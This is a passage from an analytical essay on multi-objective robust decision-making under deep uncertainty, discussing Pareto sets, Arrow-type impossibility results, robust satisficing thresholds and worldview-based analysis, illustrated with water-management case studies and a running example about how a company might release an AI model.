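Robust optimisation found few options, but all of them remained good options in other futures. They performed far worse in the expected, or reference, future, a loss that specialists call the price of robustness. This loss was smaller for plans that adjust the releases along the way. When the town could adjust them every year, hypervolume fell from 0.361 to 0.237. The loss also varied between futures, and in one of the others robust optimisation had the highest hypervolume. Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend multi-scenario MORDM for most purposes because it loses little performance in the reference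 future and needs much less computation than robust optimisation.

Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah (2026), in *Multi-objective robust decision-making approach to a joint problem under deep uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in a hypothetical case based on the Australian navy's plan to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. The objectives were to keep as many submarines available as possible and to spend as little as possible on surplus crew. The researchers found 28 strategies with MORDM and 29 with robust optimisation, then tested them all in 20,000 futures. They counted a strategy as robust if it kept an average of at least five submarines available in at least 80 percent of futures. Only 6 of the MORDM strategies passed, compared with all 29 from robust optimisation, but robust optimisation took about nine times as much computing time.

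Scenario discovery traced many of the MORDM failures to high departure rates among officers in the two lowest ranks. The box it found had a density of 0.65 and a coverage of 0.62, so it missed more than a third of the failures. Delays in delivering the submarines seemed to have almost no effect on availability. But scenario discovery can only find dangers within the ranges analysts explore, and the team let each submarine arrive at most two quarters early or late. The result is therefore little evidence about the delays of several years that a large military project might suffer.

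The navy is a single client with two goals, but researchers have also applied these methods to parties with separate interests. University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* describes using eight objectives, covering both the upstream and downstream states, to search for ways to operate Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River. Trindade, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts using many-objective optimization*, studied neighboring water utilities in North Carolina. As their title suggests, robustness can itself cause conflict, since cities that share water may disagree about whose supply a plan should protect.

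### Does a Pareto set escape Arrow's theorem?

In *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives* (2015), Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka, who support many-objective planning, use social choice theory to argue against weighting. They argue that when analysts merge several objectives into one, Arrow's theorem implies that a few of the original concerns will determine the result in ways nobody intended. When they returned to the Texas water market and compared versions of the problem with more and fewer objectives, the versions that merged objectives biased the choice of water supply. Keeping the objectives separate reduced the bias. With Borg, a modern search algorithm, it could also make the search more efficient, contrary to the usual assumption that extra objectives slow it down.

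The practical warning is sound, but Arrow's theorem does not quite imply it, because a weighted sum uses more than rankings and need not have a dictator in Arrow's sense. An objective measured on a wide scale can still dominate the total, as the growth party's scores did in the running example until their scale was halved. Analysts could fix this if they had a justified exchange rate between the objectives. Arrow's result is relevant when they have no such rate, for instance between a month's delay and a loss of trust in government.

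Keeping the objectives separate avoids a dictator, but only because a Pareto comparison leaves many pairs of options unranked. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, studied rules that may leave pairs unranked but still satisfy unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto, and are consistent wherever they do rank options. He proved that every such rule has exactly one oligarchy, a decisive group whose members each hold a veto. If any two members strictly disagree about a pair, that pair stays unranked.

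The proof resembles Arrow's. Suppose that the growth and caution parties are decisive together and that neither is decisive alone. Suppose also, changing the rankings of the running example, that the parties rank the options as follows:

- The growth party ranks Release first, Hold second and Stage third.
- The caution party ranks Stage first, Release second and Hold third.
- The dispersal party ranks Hold above Stage.

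The growth and caution parties both prefer Release to Hold, so the collective ranking places Release above Hold. If it also placed Stage level with or above Release, consistency would require it to place Stage above Hold. Only the caution party prefers Stage to Hold, so it would have prevailed against everyone else. By the argument in Arrow's proof, it would then be decisive alone, which contradicts the starting assumption. The growth party can therefore stop Stage from ranking as high as Release, and by the same reasoning the caution party also has a veto.

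An oligarchy can be a dictatorship of one, but if the rule must treat everyone alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone. Weymark showed that, with a slightly stronger Pareto condition, the one remaining rule ranks an option at least as high as another only when everyone does. The Pareto set is based on this comparison. Weymark also described a trade-off between spreading power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible, and the Pareto set is at the end where power is spread widely.

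Gibbard, who proved an earlier oligarchy theorem, objected that if everyone has a veto, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins 2016, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*). Relaxing the consistency requirement further does not help much. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules that only have to avoid cycles. They proved that when there are more options than people, at least one person can veto a certain number of pairwise comparisons, and the share of pairs that some person can veto approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows. An analyst with a handful of parties and hundreds of options is in much the same position.

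In MORDM the vetoes belong to objectives. Hurley's objection to treating criteria like voters may weaken the theorem here, but these vetoes follow from the definition of the Pareto set, which keeps an option if it does better than each rival on at least one objective. Unless there are ties, adding an objective can therefore add options to the set but never remove them. If the company in the running example consulted only the growth and caution parties, Stage would beat Hold on both parties' average scores and Hold would drop out. Adding the dispersal party brings Hold back, so all three options survive.

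Supporters of MORDM can fairly answer that they use the Pareto set only to remove inferior options, and leave people to choose among the rest. This is a good answer if the set is much smaller than the original list, which depends on how strongly the objectives conflict.

### When one objective is the opposite of another

Suppose one party wants AI to spread as fast as possible and another wants it to spread as slowly as possible. If two options differ in speed, the faster one is better on the first party's objective and the slower one is better on the second's. Neither can eliminate the other, however they compare on further objectives, because an option must be at least as good as its rival on every objective to eliminate it. So every option with a speed that no other option shares is in the Pareto set, even if it is terrible on every other objective.

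Pareto search removes nothing when two of the objectives are exact opposites and no options tie, so 100 such options would all survive. If 100 options instead had random and independent scores on two objectives, only about 5 would survive on average. When the options are sorted from best to worst on the first objective, the option in place *k* survives only if it has the best second score among the first *k*, which has a probability of 1/*k*. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 through 1/100 gives about 5.2. A similar calculation for three independent objectives gives about 14.3.

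Analysts could soften this result by treating speeds within, say, a month of each other as equal. They could then compare options of equal speed on safety or fairness and keep only the best option at each speed. The parties would still disagree about speed, but they would no longer have to consider needlessly dangerous options.

Opposed parties may also agree if they both dislike risk. Suppose one option leads to a speed between 40 and 60 on some scale, depending on the future, and another leads to a speed between 20 and 80. For the party that wants speed, the worst case is 40 under the first option and 20 under the second. For the party that wants slowness, the worst cases are 60 and 80. If both judge options by their worst case, both prefer the first. The proof above still applies to the speed in any single future, but not to measures of robustness that treat good and bad surprises differently.

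### Choosing from what remains

If most options survive the search, people have to do most of the choosing, and there is little evidence about how well many-objective displays help them. Osika and colleagues report that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of options, and that even three or four objectives can make the trade-offs overwhelming. They found no standard procedure for making a final choice from a Pareto set. Singh and colleagues supposed that seeing the trade-offs would change people's decisions, but in 2015 they said they knew of no formal study that had tested this.

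One response is to involve decision makers earlier. *Interactive multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization for decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen, 2025) proposes that they guide the search and explore one part of the Pareto set at a time, which should reduce mental effort and computing time. The paper demonstrates the idea only on an invented water problem. With opposed parties, someone would also have to decide who guides the search, because a group that looks only at the options one party likes may never learn what the others could have had.

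The search can help opposed parties more by finding options nobody had thought of. Singh and colleagues mention an aircraft design problem in which a search with ten objectives found two families of designs that earlier, more aggregated methods had missed. Something similar could happen in the running example. Suppose the company adds a version of staged release in which anyone may apply for access and an independent panel selects users by published criteria. Suppose also that the growth and caution parties score it the same as Stage, at 60 and 55 on average, while the dispersal party gives it 45, compared with 26.7 for Stage. The new option removes Stage from the Pareto set. Release and Hold remain, but the new option beats each of them by two votes to one, which ends the majority cycle.

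This works because the dispersal party objected to who would get the model, and the company could change that without changing the pace of release. If the party had objected to the spread of AI itself, the panel and its criteria would not have changed the party's score.

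## The case for thresholds that every party can accept

Parties who want opposite things can sometimes accept the same option. Suppose the growth party wants AI to spread as fast as possible and the caution party as slowly as possible, so that a Pareto search removes no options. If the growth party would accept any speed of at least 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the caution party any speed up to 60, both could accept an option at 50 without changing their minds about whether speed is good. If the growth party insisted on at least 60 and the caution party on at most 40, no option would satisfy both.

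Robust satisficing extends this idea to many futures by choosing the option that meets the thresholds in the largest share of them. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso proposed it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) as a general standard of rational choice for cases where nobody can meaningfully specify probabilities. They argued that people who try to maximise expected value in such cases may be deceiving themselves, and should instead ask what outcome would be good enough and which option would produce it under the widest set of circumstances.

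When parties can walk away from a plan, there is also a practical reason to respect their minimum demands. Neighboring water utilities can gain by sharing supplies and infrastructure, but *Navigating Regional Robustness Conflicts By Discovering Cooperative Safe Operating Spaces* warns that a regional plan may be vulnerable if one of them stops cooperating. Disaster Risk Gateway's *Robustness Conflicts* follows *Power and Pathways*, by Gold, Reed and colleagues, in saying that a robustness conflict exists when a strategy contains compromises that some of the cooperating parties find unacceptable. The three parties in the running example have less leverage than a utility, because the company can act without them.

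### Counting the futures that satisfy everyone

Let *u*(*i*, *x*, *s*) be the score that party *i* gives option *x* in future *s*, let *T*(*i*) be that party's threshold, and let *n* be the number of futures. The robustness of an option for one party is:

*R*(*i*, *x*) = (number of futures in which *u*(*i*, *x*, *s*) ≥ *T*(*i*)) / *n*

The joint version counts only the futures in which the option is good enough for everyone:

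*R*(*x*) = (number of futures in which *u*(*i*, *x*, *s*) ≥ *T*(*i*) for every party *i*) / *n*

An option may satisfy all parties at once in far fewer futures than it satisfies each party separately. If it is good enough for each of three parties in 80 percent of futures, it can be good enough for all three in 40 to 80 percent, depending on how much their bad futures overlap.

The table applies the joint version to the running example, with the same threshold for all three parties. It shows in how many of the three futures each option satisfies everyone.

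| Common threshold | Release | Stage | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 50, Release wins because it satisfies all three parties in two futures. The other options never do, because Stage never satisfies the dispersal party and Hold never satisfies the growth party. With a threshold of 20, Stage wins because it satisfies all three parties in all three futures. The winner therefore depends on the threshold, even though no party has changed its view of any option.

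Raising the threshold to 50 also has an odd effect. It selects Release, which has the worst score in the example (the caution party's zero if safeguards fail), even though *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) associates a demanding threshold with a strong aversion to risk. This happens because no option reaches 50 for every party in the future where safeguards fail, so that future drops out of the comparison. The choice then depends on the other two futures, and Release does well in both.

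### Simon, Starr and two kinds of robustness

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited time and information make decisions. In the 1950s he described a person who decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies, which saves the effort of finding the best. Lempert and colleagues cited Simon when they recommended satisficing for robust decision making.

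In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) doubt that Simon's reasons for satisficing carry over to robust satisficing. Robust satisficing compares all the options side by side, so it does not save effort by stopping a search early. They also point out that analysts cannot yet know whether the method leads to good decisions over the long run, because the decisions are recent and their effects will take decades to appear. In a later article, Thorstad defends RDM as a heuristic for institutions, which face high stakes, deliberate collectively and have to explain their decisions. His defense gives governments a reason to use the method, but it does not show that the option with the highest share is the right choice.

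The other precursor is the domain criterion, which the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Starr's rule gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures, then picks the option with the highest expected score under the largest share of these assignments.

The growth party, as before, switches from Release to Stage once the safeguards are more likely than not to fail. The possible ways to divide probability among three futures form a triangle. The assignments that give failure a probability above one half fill a smaller triangle in one corner, with sides half as long and therefore a quarter of the area. Release is therefore best under 75 percent of the assignments and Stage under the other 25 percent, so Starr's rule selects Release.

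Now suppose the growth party only wants an expected score of at least 50. Stage meets this under every assignment, because it never scores below 50. Release meets it under about 87 percent of them. Robust satisficing over the same assignments therefore selects Stage.

Mogensen and Thorstad contrast the two rules to show that wanting robustness does not commit anyone to satisficing. Starr's rule also favors an option that holds up under many assumptions, but the measure is how often the option is best. The terminology can hide this difference, because McPhail and colleagues, like many water researchers, use the name "Starr's domain criterion" for the share of futures in which an option meets a threshold.

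### Whether counting smuggles in probabilities

If all the futures are equally likely, *R*(*x*), the share of futures in which option *x* satisfies everyone, is also the probability that *x* will satisfy everyone. Mogensen and Thorstad report that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged a similar equivalence in an influential 1972 paper on robustness: their measure gives the same answer as treating the possibilities as equally likely and valuing an acceptable result at 1 and any other at 0. But supporters of robust satisficing recommend it for situations in which nobody can justify a particular set of probabilities.

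The running example shows that the way an analyst divides up the futures can affect the choice as probabilities would. With a common threshold of 40, Release satisfies everyone in two futures and Hold in one, the future in which safeguards fail. The analyst could divide that future into three, according to whether the safeguards fail through theft, misuse or a technical fault. If the parties' scores are the same in each, Hold now wins by three futures to two, although nobody has learned anything about how likely the safeguards are to fail.

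This problem affects only some results. With a threshold of 20, Stage satisfies everyone in all three futures, so it has the best chance of success whatever the probabilities. With a threshold of 50, Release has the best chance whatever the probabilities, because no other option ever satisfies everyone. The probabilities matter when each of two options succeeds in a future where the other fails, as Release and Hold do at 40. An analyst can check for this by listing the futures in which each option succeeds as well as counting them.

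Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defense that applies when analysts count probability distributions instead of futures, asking how many of the distributions compatible with the evidence give an option a satisfactory expected score. At first, the same problem seems to arise for distributions as for futures. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that anyone who assigns probabilities to probability distributions ends up with a single distribution. For example, someone who gives equal credence to a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance of failure should act as if the chance were 30 percent.

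They reply that the share of distributions need not be a probability. Probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is too vague to support any precise distribution, none of the distributions is the true one, and the share that favors an option measures only the size of that group.

They are unsure how convincing this is and note that writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. They also accept that the reply does not work for futures, since exactly one will happen. Most applications of RDM and MORDM count futures, so the charge still applies to the usual version of the method.

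Analysts can also state the assumption openly, which at least gives the parties something specific to dispute. Athanasoglou, Bosetti and Drouet (2021), in *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, compared limits on total carbon emissions up to 2100. For each limit, they took the distributions of future economic losses that different models produced, along with every weighted average of those distributions, and calculated what proportion kept losses below a chosen level with at least a chosen probability. They tentatively found that moderate limits did best at avoiding catastrophic losses. They acknowledged that this method gives all the distributions equal weight, and described how an analyst could use unequal weights to reflect more confidence in some models.

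### Futures as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad's main argument for satisficing comes from voting theory. They treat each probability distribution as a voter and each policy as a candidate. Starr's domain criterion resembles plurality voting, in which each voter names one favorite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter names every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

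Plurality voting can split the support for similar options. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with subsidies, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. The combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination, with larger and smaller subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 percent for each version. Under approval voting, most people who like one version would presumably approve the other too, so listing both would do little harm.

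This matters even more when the candidates are policies, because an analyst can divide any policy into as many versions as they like. A company could list staged release once, or separately for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 approved users. Under a rule that counts first places, staged release could lose just because it was listed as three options instead of one.

The protection depends on fixed thresholds. RDM studies often define "good enough" in terms of regret, and an option's regret can change when somebody adds another option. Suppose the growth party accepts any option within 20 points of the best available in the same future. If safeguards fail, Release scores 30 and Stage, the best option, scores 50, so Release is just acceptable. Adding an option that scores 60 would make Release unacceptable, even though Release would still score 30.

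Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They also argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if by then nobody could have prevented it. Yet a policy that led to it would have no regret, because no alternative would have done better. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret by arguing that decision makers do not want their choice to look foolish afterwards. Regret has another advantage, which the running example illustrates. In every future, each party has at least one option with zero regret, so the future still counts in that party's comparison even if all its outcomes are bad.

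The voting argument supports satisficing less than it appears to. Mogensen and Thorstad show that approval voting avoids a fault of plurality voting, but they acknowledge that other voting methods, which need no threshold, may be better than both. They consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

To keep their discussion simple, they also set aside robustness across different values, the problem that matters most to opposed parties. Lempert and colleagues had included it in their definition. They dismiss worries about strategic voting because their voters, being probability distributions, are "incapable of strategizing", but the growth, caution and dispersal parties can strategize.

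### Parties as voters

If each party only cares whether an option is acceptable, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Let *N*(*x*) be the number of parties that accept option *x*. In a vote between *x* and *y*, a party takes sides only if it accepts one and rejects the other. The other parties accept both or reject both, so they don't affect the difference between *N*(*x*) and *N*(*y*). So *x* beats *y* exactly when *N*(*x*) is larger than *N*(*y*). Majority voting therefore ranks the options by how many parties accept them, and a ranking by number cannot contain a cycle.

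Arrow's theorem does not rule out approval voting when each party sorts options only into acceptable and unacceptable. Restricting preferences to these two grades gives up Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain, but approval voting then meets his other conditions. Parties with such preferences also have no reason to lie, because leaving out an acceptable option or approving an unacceptable one never makes an acceptable outcome more likely.

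The three parties in the running example do not have such preferences, but a company could treat them as if they did. Suppose each party accepts every option it scores at 50 or more on average. The growth party accepts Release and Stage, the caution party accepts Stage and Hold, and the dispersal party accepts only Hold. There is no longer a cycle, because Stage and Hold tie with two acceptances each and Release has one.

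In the original majority votes, however, Release beat Stage by two to one, whereas Stage now beats Release by one vote to none. The growth party and the dispersal party still prefer Release, but neither preference counts as a vote because the growth party accepts both options and the dispersal party rejects both. The collective ranking became consistent because the company stopped counting these two preferences, which had helped make the ranking cycle.

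The joint version of robust satisficing is stricter than approval voting among the parties, since it credits an option in a future only if every party accepts it there. If the company instead counted each combination of party and future separately, with a threshold of 50, Release and Hold would tie for first place at six out of nine, even though Hold is never good enough for the growth party. Requiring everyone's agreement prevents this, but it also gives every party a veto, as Pareto comparisons do.

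### What a pass mark leaves out

Discarding the strength of preferences also means that a near miss counts the same as a disaster. With a threshold of 50, the results would not change if the caution party scored Release at 49 in the failure future instead of zero.

A study of Lake Mead found a similar problem in a realistic model. Bonham and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, tested 463 policies for cutting water deliveries when the reservoir runs low, each in 500 futures. They adopted three thresholds from earlier work:

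- Lake Mead should be below 1,000 feet above sea level less than 10 percent of the time.
- Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, should be below 3,490 feet less than 5 percent of the time.
- The average annual shortage in the lower part of the basin should be less than 600,000 acre-feet.

For each policy, they calculated the share of futures in which it met each of the three thresholds. They kept the policies that no other policy beat on all three shares and that met each threshold in at least 70 percent of futures, which left 14. When they then looked at each policy's worst result across all the futures, they found a problem that the thresholds alone had not revealed: 5 of the 14 led to very severe annual shortages, about a million acre-feet larger than under the others.

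This was partly because the third threshold limited the average shortage, so a policy could meet it and still cause an extreme shortage in a single year. Another threshold for the worst year could have removed the five policies, but the team found that they needed one only by looking at a different measure.

Researchers have many such measures to choose from. McPhail and colleagues describe each as three steps. The analyst first decides whether to use raw results, regret, or pass or fail, then picks which futures to include, and finally combines the results into one number. For example, a worst-case measure uses a single future, while an average uses all of them.

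One study compared ten measures of robustness, not including the threshold measure, on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on an invented Dutch river. For each pair of measures, it calculated how often both ranked the same option as more robust. The worst-case and average measures agreed on at least 90 percent of comparisons for Lake Como and the Dutch river, but on only 41 percent for Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide options had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so the worst-case measure gave them all the same score. Whether the choice of measure matters therefore depends a good deal on the problem.

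Threshold measures can also rank options very differently from other measures. Bonham and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Herman and others in which the most robust option by a regret measure was among the least robust by a threshold measure. In *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016), Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt tried five measures on European energy policy and recommended using several, since each draws attention to something different.

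This is good advice for a single client who wants to understand the options, but opposed parties can also fight over which measure to use. If the parties in the running example judged each option by its worst score, the growth party would rank Stage first and the other two would rank Hold first. Hold would then beat each of its rivals by two votes to one. A company that wanted to withhold its model could get this result by insisting on the worst-case measure, and could present that choice as technical.

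*How should diverse stakeholder interests shape evaluations of complex water resources systems* found such a conflict in a plan to transfer water between two river basins in southern India. The donor basin's ecological needs conflicted with the receiving basin's social and economic needs. The robustness rankings depended on whose priorities the researchers used, the economic sector and the attitude to risk. Compromise strategies from a computer search balanced the two basins' needs better than either the official proposal or no transfer.

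### Who sets the level

A threshold is easiest to defend when it reflects a fact outside the dispute. McPhail and colleagues recommend threshold measures for hard constraints, such as a city's need for enough water to meet demand. OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability, which Sol did not reach, has a similar purpose. It is harder to think of a fact that would determine how much concentration of power the dispersal party should tolerate.

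Past experience could also guide the choice of thresholds. Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, modeled hundreds of water users in Colorado's part of the Upper Colorado River Basin. They simulated 10,000 possible 105-year records, varying the climate, demand and some of the rules. For each user, they tried 100 thresholds, each combining the size and frequency of shortages, and marked the ones that matched what the user had experienced.

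Even thresholds that matched a user's own history could give very different results. For one irrigator, whose water right had middling priority, they gave a robustness from 3 to 99 percent. Results also differed between users under the same threshold. When Hadjimichael and colleagues required that shortages of 10 percent of demand occur no more than 80 percent of the time, the same irrigator was robust in 16 percent of the simulations and another, with a more junior right, in 60 percent. Other thresholds ranked the users differently. The researchers concluded that no single threshold would suit all users. However, they compared users and did not test whether a different threshold would lead planners to a different policy.

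A small concession can also make a threshold much easier to meet. Along one stretch of the river, wildlife officials recommend a flow of at least 23 cubic meters per second in dry conditions to protect endangered fish. The river met this flow at least 90 percent of the time in only about 40 percent of the simulations. When the requirement was relaxed to 60 to 70 percent of the time, the river met it in all of them. Someone negotiating for the fish would need to know whether the population could survive more frequent low flows.

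If the parties set their own thresholds, they can gain by overstating them. Suppose all three would honestly say 20, so that Stage wins. The growth party prefers Release on average, so it claims to need 65. Release then wins because it still satisfies everyone in two futures, while Stage now does so in only one and Hold in none. The dispersal party can also claim to need 61, more than it scores any option in any future. No option then satisfies everyone in any future, and if the company keeps the model unreleased until one does, the dispersal party gets Hold, its favorite.

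These incentives are consistent with the earlier argument that parties have no reason to lie, because that argument covers only parties with two-grade preferences. The growth party's preferences are finer, since it finds both Release and Stage acceptable but likes Release more, and it has no honest way to express this under the method.

The company could make overstatement harder by collecting the thresholds before anyone sees the scores. But setting thresholds early, like setting weights early, assumes that people already know what they want. Bonham and colleagues mention a workshop by Smith and others in which seven of nine water managers chose different policies after seeing trade-offs among four objectives instead of two. Bonham and colleagues therefore built a web tool that lets users adjust thresholds and measures as they explore the results.

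By 2023 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency responsible for Lake Mead, was expanding the tool for consultations with water utilities, states, irrigation districts, environmental agencies and tribal leaders. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 5* (2023) listed the lack of an agreed way to balance priorities as a major challenge in the basin. A tool that helps such groups learn what they can accept can also help them work out which threshold would eliminate a rival's favorite. An analyst can avoid choosing a threshold in advance by publishing the results for all of them, as in the table for the running example, but the parties would still have to agree on which row to use.

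## The case for analysing each worldview separately

Trade-off charts and threshold tables both rely on a shared model, even when the parties want opposite things. A party that thinks the model describes the wrong problem has little reason to care which row of the table the others choose. Lempert and Turner therefore ran a separate RDM analysis for each worldview, using that group's own objectives and beliefs about how the world works, and compared the solutions only afterwards.

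In his 2021 talk, Lempert quoted Kwakkel's maxim that "premature aggregation is the root of all evil in decision support". MORDM keeps stakeholders' goals separate until the stakeholders have seen the options. Lempert and Turner also kept the stakeholders' worldviews separate.

### Three models of one lake

The study is about an invented town on the shore of a clean lake. A proposed development would make some current and future residents better off and others worse off, and it could pollute the lake. Nobody knows where the lake's tipping point lies, how much the new businesses would pollute per unit of output, or how well the town's policies would work.

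Lempert and Turner took the worldviews in their study from cultural theory, which grew out of the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* explains that the theory sorts ways of life by how much outside rules govern a person and how strongly the person belongs to a bounded group. The combinations give four types, each with its own idea of fairness and its own way of assigning blame. Lempert and Turner used three of the types and left out the fatalists.

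Each type also views nature differently, according to a Portland State University course page. Egalitarians see nature as fragile, individualists see it as resilient, and hierarchists think it tolerates disturbance as long as somebody controls the disturbance. People with these views would disagree about the lake's tipping point even before they discussed what they wanted.

Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, later rebuilt the study and described its structure in terms of the XLRM lists. A worldview fixes the uncertainties, the relationships and the metrics, and the computer searches over the levers. For hierarchists and individualists, the town adjusts its regulation of pollution every year by an adaptive rule:

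*regulation* = *b* × (*x* − *g*) + *c* × *W*

Here *x* is the current pollution, *g* is the target level and *W* is a warning that pollution is nearing the tipping point. The numbers *b* and *c* determine how strongly the town reacts to each. A fourth number sets how much job training it offers at a given rate of unemployment. The alternative is a fixed rule that keeps regulation at a constant level *a*. This suits people who believe nature is too complex to manage by continual adjustment.

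The groups also judge results differently. The model computes eight outcomes over 100 time steps, including how often the lake is healthy, the worst pollution, total economic output, unemployment in the old and new industries, and inequality between the two. Each group treats some of these as objectives and others as limits that a strategy must stay within, and ignores the rest. A MORDM search then produces one Pareto set per worldview.

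### The utopia–dystopia matrix

The next step is to find out how one group's strategy would look to another. Lempert and Turner measured this by regret, but in a different sense from the gap between two scores used in earlier RDM studies. They calculated the distance between the results of the strategy and the nearest point on the other group's Pareto surface, the boundary formed by the results of its Pareto set:

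*regret* = the smallest value, over all points *p* on the surface, of √[(*y*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *p*₂)² + …]

The *y* values are the strategy's results on the other group's objectives. Suppose there are two objectives, each scored from 0 to 1. If a strategy scores 0.5 and 0.4, and the nearest point on the surface is at 0.8 and 0.8, the regret is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

This avoids asking any group for weights, but an objective on a wider scale still counts for more, as it would in a weighted sum. The measure also uses the nearest point on the surface, even if the group would much prefer a different one. A strategy that egalitarians consider a poor compromise between jobs and clean water could have zero regret because it lies on their surface.

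A utopia–dystopia matrix records the regrets. Each row is a strategy, and each column is a worldview that might turn out to be right. The diagonal cells are utopias, where a group gets its preferred strategy in the world it believes in. The other cells are dystopias, such as the one where a town regulates lightly because it expects its lake to recover, but the lake is fragile. According to Linnerooth-Bayer, the matrix shows how each group's preferred strategy would fare if another group's worldview were right.

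Lempert and Turner then used the matrix to look for a better strategy than the original ones. They designed a rule that egalitarians would find more acceptable, under which the town regulates at a constant level until pollution per unit of output drops below a threshold. They searched for versions of this rule that performed well under several worldviews at once.

The rule probably helped because it combines features that different groups wanted. Egalitarians get steady protection that does not depend on anyone reading the lake's warning signs correctly, and the other groups get a rule that can still respond to events. The threshold is a signpost, a measurement agreed in advance as a reason to change the plan. It tracks the town's industry, which is easier to measure than a lake's hidden tipping point.

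The groups can also accept such a rule for incompatible reasons. An individualist who expects industry to clean up quickly will expect the constant phase to be short, while an egalitarian who doubts this will expect it to last for decades. They cannot both be right, so one side will get a worse bargain than it expected. Analysing each worldview under its own factual assumptions makes such agreements easier to find, but it can also conceal how much they depend on one side being wrong.

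Lempert and Turner called their analysis stylised, and no real residents took part. Their analysis demonstrates a way to look for compromises, but does not show whether people who hold these worldviews would accept one.

### A landslide plan in southern Italy

In a commentary on the study, Linnerooth-Bayer draws on a real dispute to argue that drawing up shared objectives, agreeing on weights and looking for Pareto solutions does not work in deep conflicts. People share their values with allies, colleagues and institutions, so although they may well converge during a series of workshops, they typically change back when they return to their usual surroundings. If the analysis lets each group keep its worldview, members can support a compromise without breaking with their allies.

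Her example is Nocera Inferiore, a town below a mountain prone to landslides. According to IIASA (2016), the Austrian research institute where she works, a slide there killed three people in 2005, and three years later the municipal council rejected a protection scheme designed by outside experts. A three-year research project funded by the European Commission then tried to break the deadlock. The researchers interviewed 43 people and grouped their opinions into three narratives:

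- Building and industry on the mountain are the problem, and the town should respond with hiking trails, parks and organic gardens.
- Heavier rainfall is the problem, and safety requires at least some concrete barriers and holding ponds.
- Lack of money is the problem, and the town should compare costs and benefits, which might mean relocating the few homes at highest risk.

Participants chose the narrative closest to their own view and then rewrote it as a group. Linnerooth-Bayer says they took this task very seriously. Each group worked separately with technical experts to design its preferred plan, so the experts supplied several options instead of one recommendation. The groups then negotiated a joint package of measures without having to agree on what had caused the problem.

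They reached a compromise in 2011, but weADAPT's *Co-designed nature-based solution in Nocera Inferiore, Italy* reports that the region didn't transfer the money until 2018, when construction began. The works cost €637,000, compared with the €7.2 million the authorities had once set aside for protection. They consisted mainly of maintaining the slope and reinforcing three channels with stone and vegetation, along with small structures to catch debris.

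The plan survived seven years of delay, which fits Linnerooth-Bayer's view that compromises last longer when nobody has to give up their worldview. But the finished works look more like the first group's plan than an even mixture of all three. Residents and the victims' committee fiercely opposed relocation, and weADAPT lists limited funding as one of the main reasons the town chose natural measures over concrete. Tight budgets might have led to much the same result without the three groups. The parties also shared the basic goal of preventing more landslides.

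Nobody used Lempert and Turner's calculations in this case, so it is better evidence for separating the groups than for the calculations themselves. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks their method could have been quite helpful in the final negotiation, but worries that its sophistication might keep people from taking part. She also notes that computer models have a mixed record in helping negotiators. She hopes that games and simpler interactive tools can make it easier for people to participate.

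### Whose worldviews to model

An analyst who models worldviews has to decide which ones exist. In another commentary, *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, Stern (2021) objected to taking worldviews from a social theory. He argued that analysts should first ask stakeholders what concerns bear on the decision and then build models to address them, because this makes deliberation more likely to be competent and legitimate. He also thought the added complexity of Lempert and Turner's models could make them less accessible and less trusted.

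The Italian project came close to following Stern's advice. The researchers used cultural theory to help group the interviews, but the narratives only loosely matched its types, and their content came from local people, who then revised it. Linnerooth-Bayer herself notes that many people hold hybrid views and that other theories of values could serve as well. In the running example, an analyst with three ready-made worldviews might classify the dispersal party as egalitarian and give it a model in which the world is fragile. This would miss the party's complaint about who holds the model.

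Stern's approach seems safer for a new subject such as AI, where the groups are still forming. But interviews reach only the people someone thought to interview, whereas a theory can at least prompt the analyst to check whether a familiar point of view is missing.

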